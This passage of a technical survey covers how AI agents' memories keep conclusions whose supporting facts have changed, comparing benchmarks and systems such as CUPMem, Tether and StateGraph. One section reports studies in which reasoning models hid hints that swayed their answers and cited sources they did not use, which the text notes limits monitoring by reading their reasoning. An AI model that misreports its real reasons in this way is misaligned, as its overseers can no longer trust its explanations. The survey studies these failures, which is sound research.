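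Each of Chao and colleagues' 400 scenarios hides two remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it unrelated conversation. The later remark implies, but doesn't state, that the earlier one is out of date. In some scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the change affects something else, as the broken leg affects the commute. Language models drafted the scenarios from a list of 104 everyday attributes, and human experts reviewed and edited them.

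The benchmark has three prompts for each scenario. In the cycling scenario, one is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. Another is a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", worded as if the old fact were still true. The last is an ordinary request for a commuting plan that mentions neither remark. A language model grades the answers, and it agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

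| Percent correct, May 2026 | Direct: same fact | Direct: knock-on | False premise: same fact | False premise: knock-on | Ordinary request: same fact | Ordinary request: knock-on | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
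| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-MEM | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Systems did worst on questions that assumed an outdated fact. When asked whether a fact had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro could nearly always say that it had, but it usually answered as if the old fact were still true when a question assumed it. Almost every system did worse when one change affected other facts than when only a single fact changed.

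The memory systems in the lower half of the table all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the fair comparison is with that model's 8.7%. Of the existing systems shown, only LightMem beat it. Even this comparison favours the plain model a little, because the full history didn't fit in its context window and the researchers shortened it by cutting unrelated conversations, so the model's input always included the two remarks that mattered.

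LightMem's records show that when the later remark came in, the system's search found the outdated entry among its top three results in 60.5% of cases, but the system judged only 3.3% of those entries to need an update. Both versions stayed in memory. When the direct question was asked, the new remark was among the top 20 results 77.5% of the time, while the outdated entry ranked first 88.2% of the time.

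STALE's dependencies come from common sense about people's lives, and some are guesses. In one knock-on example, a user who had settled in Portland mentions a bark scorpion in a boot and relentless dry heat. The benchmark then treats "lives in Portland" as no longer true, although the user might be on holiday.

Recorded justifications would do little to help an agent on STALE. The entry about cycling came from a true remark by the user, which nobody has retracted. The agent lacks the knowledge that a broken leg affects cycling, which the problem solver would have to supply in a truth maintenance system. An agent could also get a perfect score on STALE without recording what c is based on.

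### CUPMem

CUPMem is the prototype that Chao and colleagues built in response. It files each entry under a fixed scheme of life domains, each with its own slots. When a new conversation arrives, a language model extracts what has changed, and the system collects the older entries that the change might affect:

candidates = entries in the changed slots ∪ entries in slots the change could affect ∪ the k most similar entries elsewhere

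The broken leg changes a slot for the user's physical condition. The model should flag the commute as something this could affect, so the cycling entry becomes a candidate for review even though it shares no words with the new remark. The model then keeps each candidate, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown. "Unknown" works much like the label OUT in a JTMS, because the assistant stops relying on cycling without concluding that the user now drives. When answering a question, the assistant treats only active entries as current facts and can use stale ones only as history.

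The method raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On false premises, where the plain model had scored zero, it scored 78% and 75%. On ordinary requests it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. The choice of GPT-4o-mini may partly explain these low scores. When *TRACE* ran CUPMem with a Qwen model on a small set of the knock-on scenarios, CUPMem scored 75% on ordinary requests and 80.6% overall, though it used more tokens than the other methods in the comparison. In the original tests, CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, against $0.02 for LightMem.

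It is also unclear whether CUPMem's result on STALE relied on labels showing which sessions contained the conflict. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) ran the released code on medical conversations and let it process the whole history, because those benchmarks had no such labels. If the code did use them on STALE, the 68.0% overstates how well it would do without them.

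CUPMem's scheme records which kinds of fact bear on which other kinds, but not which entry the agent derived from which. It would represent Hansson's Abe and Bob identically, although they hold the same beliefs about the steel subsidy for different reasons, and the model would have to guess which of them should change his mind about Ms Smith.

### What the usual benchmarks don't test

Chao and colleagues compared STALE with seven other memory benchmarks. None of the seven tested whether a change to one fact invalidates another. Two of them, LongMemEval and FactConsolidation, tested contradictions, but only explicit ones.

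A simple rule can do well on explicit contradictions. *TEPA* (2026) tested several methods on the shortest version of FactConsolidation, part of the MemoryAgentBench suite, where each question depends on one updated fact. A program that kept only the latest value for each fact scored 89.0%, the same as *TEPA*'s own, much more elaborate method. A memory that added every value without replacing any scored 58.3%. Overwriting old values wouldn't help the purchasing agent, though, because no newer value for c ever arrives.

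The scores fall sharply when a question combines several updated facts. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) collects figures published in 2025 for the longest version of the same test. MemGPT correctly answered 28% of the single-fact questions and 3% of the combined ones. GPT-4o, with the whole text in its context window, correctly answered 60% and 5%.

Wang and colleagues, who designed PACMI, built a test closer to the pump example. In each of its 100 cases, one memory supports a second, which the agent used in a third. New evidence then undermines the chain, while three other memories, including one with similar wording, should stay unchanged. But each link has only one support, so a system that withdrew every descendant of a retracted entry would pass. That system would also cancel the clinic's order, even though the registry still justified it.

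The largest gap is in testing summaries. Chao and colleagues' comparison covers six properties of a memory benchmark, and deletion is not among them. Zhao and colleagues did delete sources and check the summaries made from them. A full test would also have to check that the rest of each summary survives. An agent that had condensed W, the email and the price list into one paragraph could pass a deletion test by deleting the whole paragraph, and the clinic would lose its purchasing policy along with the forged certificate.

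## Can an agent record what a conclusion rests on as it writes it?

An agent has the most information about the grounds for a conclusion when it draws it. When the clinic's agent writes "Alder is acceptable", its context window contains both the entry about the certificate and the email about purchasing policy. When the agent learns months later that W is a forgery, the news concerns only a web page, and c and the plan to order are probably no longer in the context window.

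In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang and colleagues describe Tether, a memory they built around this difference. Tether records dependencies while they are visible and checks them whenever the agent reads its memory. PACMI, an earlier system with the same lead author, took its dependency edges from annotations in the test data.

### A library, a model and a revoked key

In one of the study's simulated histories, a user pastes a document showing that a software library, grouse v2, uses a machine-learning model, aspen v3, which is signed with a key, onyx v4. The agent runs a verification tool on all three. They pass, and the verdicts are stored in the agent's memory. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a security advisory about the revocation of onyx v4. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2.

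An agent whose memory held only separate facts found the entry "Library grouse v2 passed verification" and published the library without checking it. The entry was true when the agent wrote it, but the advisory about the key didn't mention the library, and the request to publish didn't mention the key.

Even a perfect reasoner could not reliably do better with a memory like this. Suppose two copies of the store are identical except that one has an entry saying that the key, onyx v4, has failed. The user asks for grouse v2, and the search fetches the same ten or so entries from both copies, none of them about the key. The model then gets the same input in both cases, so it will make the same decision or, if its output is random, publish with the same probability. The agent should refuse if the key has failed and publish otherwise, so to be right in both cases it has to run the check again,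 which its memory should have made unnecessary.

A better model doesn't solve this, because the evidence isn't in its input. The program has to either fetch the key's entry along with the library's or, as Tether does, change the library's entry before the agent reads it.

The argument applies only when the fetched entries include nothing about the failed item, which was usually the case in the study's tests. Wang and colleagues looked at cases where the agent acted on an outdated pass without a check. The agent published 645 of 657 failing objects when it saw no entry about the failure, and 199 of 318 when it saw at least one. Even when the researchers showed the whole store to both the model that wrote the memory and the agent that read it, the agent published a quarter of the objects whose failure lay further up the chain.

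In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) found the same two weaknesses in six memory systems. In their test, a user states a rule, such as which medicine to switch to if a health condition changes, and later reports the change. The systems, all running on the small model GPT-4.1 mini, gave the right new value 3% of the time. When no rule gave the new value and the right answer was "uncertain", they were right 1% of the time. Most had stored both the rule and the change. Some then failed to retrieve the change, while others retrieved it but the model still gave the old value.

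Only a plain text file maintained by Claude Opus 4.7 did much better, scoring 32% and 59% on a smaller set of cases, at about 70 times the cost. When Opus wrote down a fact, it added a note of what the fact depended on. When a change came in, it searched for those notes and rewrote the values. Two other memory systems gained almost nothing from Opus because they broke the text into separate facts and lost the notes.

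### One extra field

Tether stores short entries, each about one subject. After every session, a language model that Wang and colleagues call the writer reads the transcript and about ten stored entries, then decides what to add, change or remove. If the agent ran a check, the writer stores the verdict for the exact version the agent checked. The verdict can be true, false or null, where null means nothing is established either way.

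All this would be the same in a plain fact memory. Tether adds a field to each verdict, called derived_from, which lists the exact versions that the verdict rests on. The writer's instructions for filling it in take up one paragraph. For the library, the store looks like this after the revocation:

| Object | Stored verdict | derived_from | What the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| grouse v2 | passed | aspen v3 | unsettled |
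| aspen v3 | passed | onyx v4 | unsettled |
| onyx v4 | failed | nothing | failed |

The last column comes from a program that runs whenever the agent reads its memory. It follows the derived_from fields through the whole store, including entries that the search did not fetch. If a passing verdict traces back through any number of steps to a version whose verdict is false or null, the program shows the agent null instead of the passing verdict. This takes about 0.07 milliseconds and no model call. The agent never sees the edges, and the program never writes its result back to the store.

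A withdrawn verdict becomes unsettled because losing support is not evidence of failure. Similarly, OUT does not mean false in a JTMS. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) measures the difference for software. It tested a program that flagged every stored claim a code change could reach. The program caught every tracked claim that had become false, but only 41% of the claims it flagged were false. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory for coding agents, likewise has a third outcome, "unprovable", for claims whose dependency has changed when the agent can't see the new content.

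derived_from is what a truth maintenance system would call the in-list of a single justification. This suits software, where a library fails if any of its components fails. But it can't represent alternative supports for a conclusion, so after the forgery Tether would mark a, c, d and p as unsettled even with the registry intact. This over-withdrawal does little harm, because an agent that reads "unsettled" checks the registry again and the clinic still gets its pumps.

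Tether also withdraws more verdicts than necessary, by design. It treats any version as doubtful once a higher version of the same object appears in the store, because it has no way to distinguish the upgrades that matter. In the main tests, this rule withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct. None of these withdrawals led to a bad publication, but each required another check. The version stays doubtful even after a fresh pass, so the agent has to repeat the check every time it needs that verdict.

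### What the Fallout benchmark measures

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues wrote Fallout, a program that generates long simulated work histories in software, scientific research and manufacturing. The objects in a history depend on one another in chains, trees and other patterns. A key, a dataset or a batch of material fails at least five sessions after the agent verified the objects that depend on it. Either the user passes on a notice about the failed object alone, or the agent discovers the failure through its own check.

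The user then asks the agent to publish three to five objects, and the agent must publish or hold each one. It can run a check that shows whether an object passes, but not why. The main dataset has 60 of these histories and 2,903 publishing decisions. An agent without memory recorded each history once, so all the memories used the same conversations. The main runs used GPT-6 Luna for every role. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, places Luna in OpenAI's lower price tier, below the more powerful GPT-6 Astra.

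The researchers told the agent to reuse whatever was already established in its memory and to check only the rest. The first column of figures below covers objects whose failure lay at least one step away, and the last covers objects that no failure had affected.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object, overall | Checks per unaffected object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
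| Plain facts | 62% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Plain facts, flushed after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.15 |

With the plain fact memory, the agent published 1.2% of the objects that had themselves failed, 55% of the objects one step downstream of a failure, and 71% of those three or more steps downstream. Of the 1,364 failing objects downstream, it published 844 with plain facts and 4 with Tether. The two memories differed only in the extra field and the withdrawals based on it, so this comparison isolates the effect of the edges well.

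A-Mem and Graphiti, the program behind Zep, look fairly safe in the table, but mostly because the agent didn't rely on them. It re-checked more than 80% of objects even before anything had failed. A-Mem's text mentioned the failed item in over 99% of the affected cases and was about sixteen times as long as Tether's. The agent seems to have treated it as background reading and looked things up again, which is safe but saves little work.

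The flushing method is a stronger alternative to Tether. It needs no edges because it marks every verdict from before the latest failure as unsettled. It was as safe as Tether downstream but needed 32% more checks. Failures in Fallout come late and close together, which favours flushing. If they kept arriving, the agent would have to check almost everything. But where failures are rare and checks take few resources, flushing may be more sensible. A narrower flush, which withdrew only verdicts on objects that shared a stored fact with the failed one, worked at one step (1.4%) but missed about half of the failing objects further away.

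Tether adds overhead beyond the checks, because the writer uses 21% more tokens than it does with plain facts. Tether still uses fewer tokens overall than checking everything if each check takes more than about 5,400 tokens, and this threshold is lower if the agent handles many requests from the same history. Tether makes more difference when checks are limited. In a smaller test that allowed half a check per object, an agent with no memory had to hold back 44% of the sound objects, while the agent with Tether held back 1 of 279.

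The researchers also tried other uses of the same edges. When the program showed the agent the entries behind each verdict and left the judgement to it, the agent made fewer checks but published 2.6% of the failing objects downstream. When the program instead wrote each withdrawal into the store as a null, the figure was 2.0%. The writer read those nulls in later sessions, turned 53 of them back into passes, and became worse at marking down the objects that had themselves failed. An agent's memory should therefore store what the program worked out separately from what somebody reported, at least if a language model edits both.

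### When an edge is missing

Edge recall is the share of true dependencies that the memory has recorded. In the main dataset it was 2,574 of 2,578, but the user always stated the dependency in the same message that asked for the check, usually by pasting something like a build log, so the writer only had to copy it. Fallout doesn't test dependencies that the writer would have to infer. The clinic's agent would face that harder task with c, because no document states that "Alder is acceptable" rests on a and b. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which tries to infer such edges from past conversations and tests each one by asking whether the conclusion would survive without its premise.

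Even with stated dependencies, timing matters. In a 20-history variant, Wang and colleagues sometimes had the user state a dependency in a session of its own:

| When the user stated the dependency | Edge recall | Failing objects published with Tether |
|---|---|---|
| In the session with the check | 1.000 | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 0.840 | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 0.658 | 22.1% |

The plain fact memory stayed between 57% and 63% throughout, so Tether still helped a lot. When the dependency came first, the writer recorded all 274 edges whose statement the search had fetched and none of the other 52. When the dependency came later, the writer had to amend a stored verdict, and it did so for 162 of the 236 verdicts it could see. It was instructed to amend an entry when the entry's standing changed, and learning what a verdict rests on doesn't change its standing. The researchers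 suggest attaching edges to the entries that state the dependencies, so the writer wouldn't have to amend old verdicts. The 22.1% comes from few histories, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Almost all the unsafe publications came from incomplete chains. The agent published 1 of the 370 failing objects whose chain was complete, and 40 of the 81 whose chain was missing an edge. When the researchers gave Tether the true edges, its unsafe rate across the whole variant fell from 9.1% to 0.2%.

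A single gap is enough to stop a withdrawal, so long chains are fragile. If the memory records each edge with probability r, and the errors are independent, then a chain of d steps is complete with probability rᵈ:

| Edge recall | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 0.84 | 84% | 71% | 59% | 50% |
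| 0.658 | 66% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

In the pump example without the registry, the plan is four steps from the forged page, through a, c and d. With a recall of 0.84, a retraction of the page would reach the plan only about half the time. Reaching it 95% of the time would require a recall of nearly 0.99.

Real errors are not independent. Recall over the whole variant was also 0.84, yet 82% of the chains were complete, partly because the missing edges all belonged to groups of objects whose dependencies the user had stated separately. The researchers came closer to the idealised case by deleting edges at random from the main dataset. With 5%, 10% and 20% of edges gone, the agent published 5.8%, 10.5% and 21.2% of the failing objects downstream. These figures are close to a simple estimate, in which p is the share of deleted edges:

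unsafe rate at distance d ≈ (rate with plain facts at distance d) × (1 − (1 − p)ᵈ)

With a fifth of the edges missing, this gives 11% at one step, 22% at two and 35% at three. Once a chain has a gap, Tether is no better than the plain fact memory.

False edges did much less damage. Adding enough of them to increase the total number of edges by a fifth left the unsafe rate unchanged and raised the checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30. A writer that isn't sure whether a conclusion rests on something should therefore record the edge if the agent will be able to check the conclusion again. Otherwise, the agent may needlessly doubt a sound decision and hold it back.

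*When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (Retinraj, 2026) tested recorded dependencies on tasks closer to the clinic's. Agents chose suppliers, scheduled jobs and shared out resources, and a model extracted the dependencies from the records each agent had read. It recovered 94.9% of the dependencies with GPT-6 Luna and 82.4% with the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol. After each of four updates to the facts, the agent reconsidered only the decisions that the extracted dependencies pointed to. The whole plan was then correct 87.6% of the time with Luna and 73.3% with Sol, compared with 99.4% and 100% when the agent reconsidered every decision.

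The stronger model did worse because it read less. Once an agent found that supplier A was eligible, it had no need to look at B and C, so the record of its reasoning left them out. When A later became ineligible, the edges didn't lead to B or C. The conclusion "Alder is the best choice" has the same problem, since it rests on the other makers' prices as well as Alder's. When Retinraj gave the extracting model a list of which records existed, without their contents, Sol's plans were all correct on 60 new tasks, but Luna's were correct only 84.8% of the time.

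In a smaller test, deleting about 30% of the edges left no plan fully correct with either model. This measure is strict because a plan contained about fifteen decisions and a single outdated one failed it. Following the edges for only one step left 9.2% of plans fully correct.

### When nobody records the failure

Complete chains don't help if the memory doesn't record a failure. With GPT-6 Luna and Tether, the agent made 15 unsafe publications in the main dataset, and in 11 of them it published the failed object itself. In all 11, the user had mentioned the failure in passing while asking for something else, and the writer handled the request but left the object's old pass in place. The other four came from a history in which the writer missed the failure altogether. The agent published 11 of the 205 objects whose own failure the user had mentioned in passing, and none of the 304 whose own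 failure the user had asked it to confirm or a check had revealed.

Weaker models miss more. Wang and colleagues repeated the main test with three open-weight models, each of which both wrote the memory and acted on it:

| Model | Failing objects published, plain facts | Failing objects published, Tether |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 11% |
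| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78% | 30% |

With the last of these, missing edges and unrecorded failures each accounted for about half of the downstream errors. The model left 22% of the failures mentioned in passing unrecorded, compared with 1.7% for Luna. For objects that had themselves failed, Tether was worse than plain facts (24% compared with 9%). With A-Mem, Graphiti or Mem0, the same model published almost nothing unsafe, because it ignored the memory and checked almost every object.

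In the 20-history variant, where many edges were missing, the ranking also depended on how much the agent relied on its memory. When it could re-check as it liked, the agent was safer with A-Mem and Graphiti, at 2% to 3%, than with Tether. When the researchers told it to publish anything its memory showed as passing, the figures rose to 37% with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti, against 12% with Tether. The researchers recommend that an agent with incomplete edges still verify everything if even one failing publication would be unacceptable.

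The last test used 24 real security advisories for software written in Go, along with real libraries and invented services built on them. Each Go library comes with a file listing what it requires, and Tether's writer recovered 332 of 334 edges from these files. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, the agent published 62% of the failing downstream objects when it used plain facts and none when it used Tether.

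When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, both memories let through about two thirds of the vulnerable modules themselves. These advisories give a range of versions, so the writer has to work out which stored versions fall inside it. Tether's writer marked down a vulnerable version for only 1 advisory in 12. Tether still stopped every failing object downstream, but only because it has a rule about higher versions and the repaired release was already in the store. Without that rule, the agent published 54% of them. The test counted a library as failing if it required a vulnerable version, even if it never ran the vulnerable code, so some of the publications counted as unsafe might have been harmless.

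## Are the recorded reasons the real ones?

Unlike Stallman and Sussman's program, a language model keeps no exact record of the facts behind each conclusion. Tether's writer could copy dependencies that the user had stated, and in MemShift, Xu and colleagues supply the true dependencies with the test cases. No one gives the clinic's agent the dependencies when it writes c.

The program can get the missing edges in four ways. It can record the reasons the model lists, treat everything in the prompt as a reason, use an attribution method to estimate each entry's influence, or ask a model a counterfactual question. Suppose that when the agent wrote c, its prompt contained a, b, the price list L, a note about another maker's certified pumps, and an instruction to keep notes short.

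| Source of the edges | What it records for c | What it can miss | What it can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares its reasons | a and b, if the model reports them correctly | Something that swayed the model but that it didn't name | An entry that merely sounds like c |
| Everything in the prompt counts | All five entries | Entries the agent read earlier, or never opened | L, the note and the instruction |
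| An attribution method estimates influence | Entries whose removal changes the output | Either of two entries with the same content | The instruction, because it changed the wording |
| A model answers a counterfactual question | Entries that c could not do without | Links that nobody asked about | A plausible link that played no part |

### Causes and supports

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model's answer causally depended on the document. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this down and then look for a document that agrees, which makes the citation correct but not faithful.

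After a retraction, the agent mainly needs to know what supports its conclusions. If a and b are enough for c, the agent can keep c for as long as it has both, whatever led the model to write it. Causes matter more when the stated reasons allow more than one conclusion. Suppose W also said that hospitals preferred Alder, and this led the model to choose Alder over a rival with similar prices. The agent records only that d rests on c and L. When W turns out to be a forgery, the registry still supports a, so the agent keeps d, although the model chose Alder because of the forged claim.

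### Asking the model

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested how often models acknowledge such influences. Twelve open-weight reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, each answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without various hints, such as an answer the user favoured. When a hint changed the answer, the working acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Young also cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates depend partly on the classification method, since three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

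A keyword search found acknowledgements of influences in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A memory that stores only the reasons in the final answer would therefore lose many that the model had written down. Unacknowledged influences also limit how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

Models can also name a source they didn't use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages and had it cite one for each sentence of its answer. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model first answered correctly that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon,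 although the article was still among the five passages.

The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. These rates measure how often four words moved a citation, which is not quite the same as how often ordinary citations are wrong. But entries in an agent's memory often repeat one another's words. If the purchasing agent has written "Alder passed our acceptance check" in a note, the model could cite that note for c instead of a and b.

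A program can test a declared reason by changing it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes altering the factors a model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For c, the program could replace a with "Alder's certificate has lapsed" and run the model again. Researchers can also use such tests in training, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvement on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another.

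### Counting everything in the prompt

The program that assembles the prompt can log what the prompt contains without relying on the model's account. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a gate that uses such a log. The gate rejects a write to memory if anything the agent read for that write has since changed, even if the changed item didn't support the write.

Most of what a memory system puts in a prompt has no visible effect. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, recorded 8,000 runs of a coding agent using three memory systems, and had a language model judge what the agent did with each entry it received. In an average delivery, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries were irrelevant, depending on the system, and the agent acted on only 0.4% to 4.1%. It made no visible use of 51% to 80% of the relevant entries. The judge counted an entry as used only when there was specific evidence,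 so it may have missed subtler influences.

If the agent treats every entry in the prompt as necessary, it will withdraw far too many conclusions. Suppose 2% of entries turn out to be worthless within a year, independently of one another. A conclusion that needs two entries loses its support with probability 1 − 0.98² = 4.0%. If the prompt contained twenty entries and the agent records them all as necessary, it withdraws the conclusion with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33.2%. That may be tolerable where re-checking takes little effort, because a false edge in Tether mainly forces a needless re-check, as Wang and colleagues point out.

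The log can also be incomplete. In just over half of the cases where the coding agent acted on an entry, it first did so at least one step after the entry arrived. By the time an agent writes a conclusion, the entry it was based on may have left the context window. The log also omits anything the agent never opened, such as a rival's price list, and Retinraj identifies these unvisited alternatives as one cause of failed repairs.

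### Removing an entry to see what changes

Context attribution tries to measure which parts of a prompt contributed to a response. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) focuses on the leave-one-out method, which compares how probable the response is with and without one part:

influence of entry i = log P(response | whole prompt) − log P(response | prompt without i)

Its algorithm estimated these values accurately for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. But even an exact value can mislead an agent that has to handle retractions. Removing either W or R from the prompt has little effect on a if the other is still there. Both therefore score near zero, and the agent may record that a rests on neither.

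Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, design their score to behave this way. An entry gets credit only for information that the rest of the prompt doesn't provide, so two exact duplicates both get zero. This is meant to stop repetition from looking like agreement between sources, which makes sense if R copied W. But using the score to decide which edges to store would be a mistake, because neither W nor R would have an edge to a, and retracting them later would not affect a.

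The program has to remove W and R together to find both supports. With twenty entries in the prompt, testing every pair takes 190 runs on top of the 20 single removals. A conclusion with three independent supports requires testing triples, and there are 1,140 of them.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods on cybersecurity questions, each with six background passages. With one model, Qwen3-32B, the best method's three top-ranked passages alone gave the same accuracy gain as the full context. Removing those three lost only 44% of that gain, because the other passages could supply much of the same information.

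Knowledge from training can hide an entry's contribution in the same way. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned each model on some of the passages and repeated the attribution. The rankings from before and after fine-tuning agreed only weakly, scoring 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. They also adapted the methods to identify which passages the model had learned in training, and the results were close to chance. If the purchasing agent's model had learned about Alder's certificate in training, removing W might change nothing, so the agent would record no edge from W to a. The model might also keep treating Alder as certified after the agent had withdrawn a.

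Attribution can also go wrong when the model writes intermediate steps. If the model first writes "Alder is certified" and then concludes that Alder is acceptable, the conclusion depends on W through that sentence. According to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), existing methods ignore this indirect influence and so attribute conclusions to the wrong parts of the prompt. The paper instead builds a graph of which pieces of text influenced which, and uses it to trace the conclusion back to the prompt.

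### StateGraph's counterfactual question

An agent can check whether one memory entry depends on another, instead of measuring what influenced the model. StateGraph, which Wang and colleagues described in November 2026, makes this check in three stages.

The first is to find pairs of entries worth asking about, since comparing every pair would take too many model calls. StateGraph uses six kinds of cue:

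- both entries concern the same entity, event or task
- the agent inferred one from the other in an earlier turn
- a tool call used one entry and produced the other
- the agent committed to a plan because of an entry
- both entries apply to the same limited period
- the conversation contains linking words such as "because" or "so we can"

A language model then checks whether either item in each pair depends on the other, and drops pairs with no clear dependence. Similar wording can put a pair on the list, but it isn't enough to create an edge.

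In the second stage, the model judges whether the second entry in each remaining pair would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. The edge is strict if the second entry would fail. It is weak if the first entry contributes but the second would survive or become doubtful without it. If the second would be unaffected, there is no edge. In the pump example, the edge from a to c is strict, because the email alone doesn't make Alder acceptable. The note about another maker's pumps gets no edge to c, even if the wording is very similar.

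The third stage begins when an entry fails. StateGraph follows the edges to each dependent entry and looks for other current evidence that would support it, ignoring anything that depends on the failed entry.

| Edge from the failed entry | Other support found? | What happens to the dependent entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | StateGraph withdraws it and goes on to its dependents |
| Strict | Yes | It stays |
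| Weak | No | StateGraph marks it uncertain and goes no further |
| Weak | Yes | It stays |

These rules handle the loss of W correctly, because the search finds R. But they can fail if R is lost later. Suppose the agent stores "W is reliable" first and "R is reliable" some weeks later. The edge from W to a is strict, because a had no other support when StateGraph tested that edge, while the edge from R is weak. If R fails first and then W, StateGraph withdraws a, c, d and p. If W fails first and then R, StateGraph only marks a as uncertain, because the edge from R is weak. The plan to order then stays current unless the system tests that edge again. A JTMS would withdraw the plan in either order, because it stores the two supports as separate justifications.

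### How well StateGraph works

Wang and colleagues tested StateGraph on StateChangeBench, a set of 50 short cases they wrote. In one case, an agent prints a courier label for a parcel to 12 Elm Street, uses the label's route to estimate that the parcel will arrive on Thursday, and queues an email announcing the arrival day. The user then corrects the address. StateGraph withdrew the label, the estimate and the email, and kept an unrelated gift note.

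The main score, Impact-F1, compares the entries that a system withdrew with those it should have withdrawn as a consequence of the change:

F1 = 2 × correct withdrawals / (2 × correct withdrawals + wrong withdrawals + missed withdrawals)

The next table gives Impact-F1 by the number of steps from the change. Over-withdrawal is the share of sound entries that the system withdrew.

| System | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more | All | Over-withdrawal |
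|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 49.8 | 17.2% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 | 59.5 | 12.1% |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 64.3 | 10.6% |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 79.5 | 5.2% |
| StateGraph without the counterfactual question | 75.6 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 65.9 | 19.0% |
| StateGraph without the search for other support | 77.1 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 68.2 | 21.0% |
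| StateGraph without following edges | 71.2 | 38.4 | 17.9 | 45.6 | 7.0% |

Without the counterfactual question, StateGraph followed every candidate edge, and over-withdrawal rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. Removing the search for other support had a similar effect. StateGraph used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with 90,600 for the researchers' own version of CUPMem.

StateGraph was less successful at recovering the edges themselves. The discovery stage proposed only 62.5% of the true edges, so the system never evaluated the rest. The final edges had an F1 of 61.7, below the Impact-F1 of 79.5. The scores can differ because edge F1 covers every dependency in all 50 cases, while Impact-F1 covers only the withdrawals in the 40 cases that have any. A wrong or missing edge lowers Impact-F1 only if it changes what the system withdraws.

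Suppose there is no registry, and the purchasing agent's memory contains the edges from W to a, a to c, c to d and d to p, but lacks those from E to b, b to c and L to d. Four of the seven edges are recorded and none are wrong, so edge F1 is 8/11, or 73%. Retracting W still withdraws everything it should, so Impact-F1 is 100%. But if the email turned out to be false, the agent would keep c, d and p. A high Impact-F1 on one change does not mean that the memory will handle the next change correctly.

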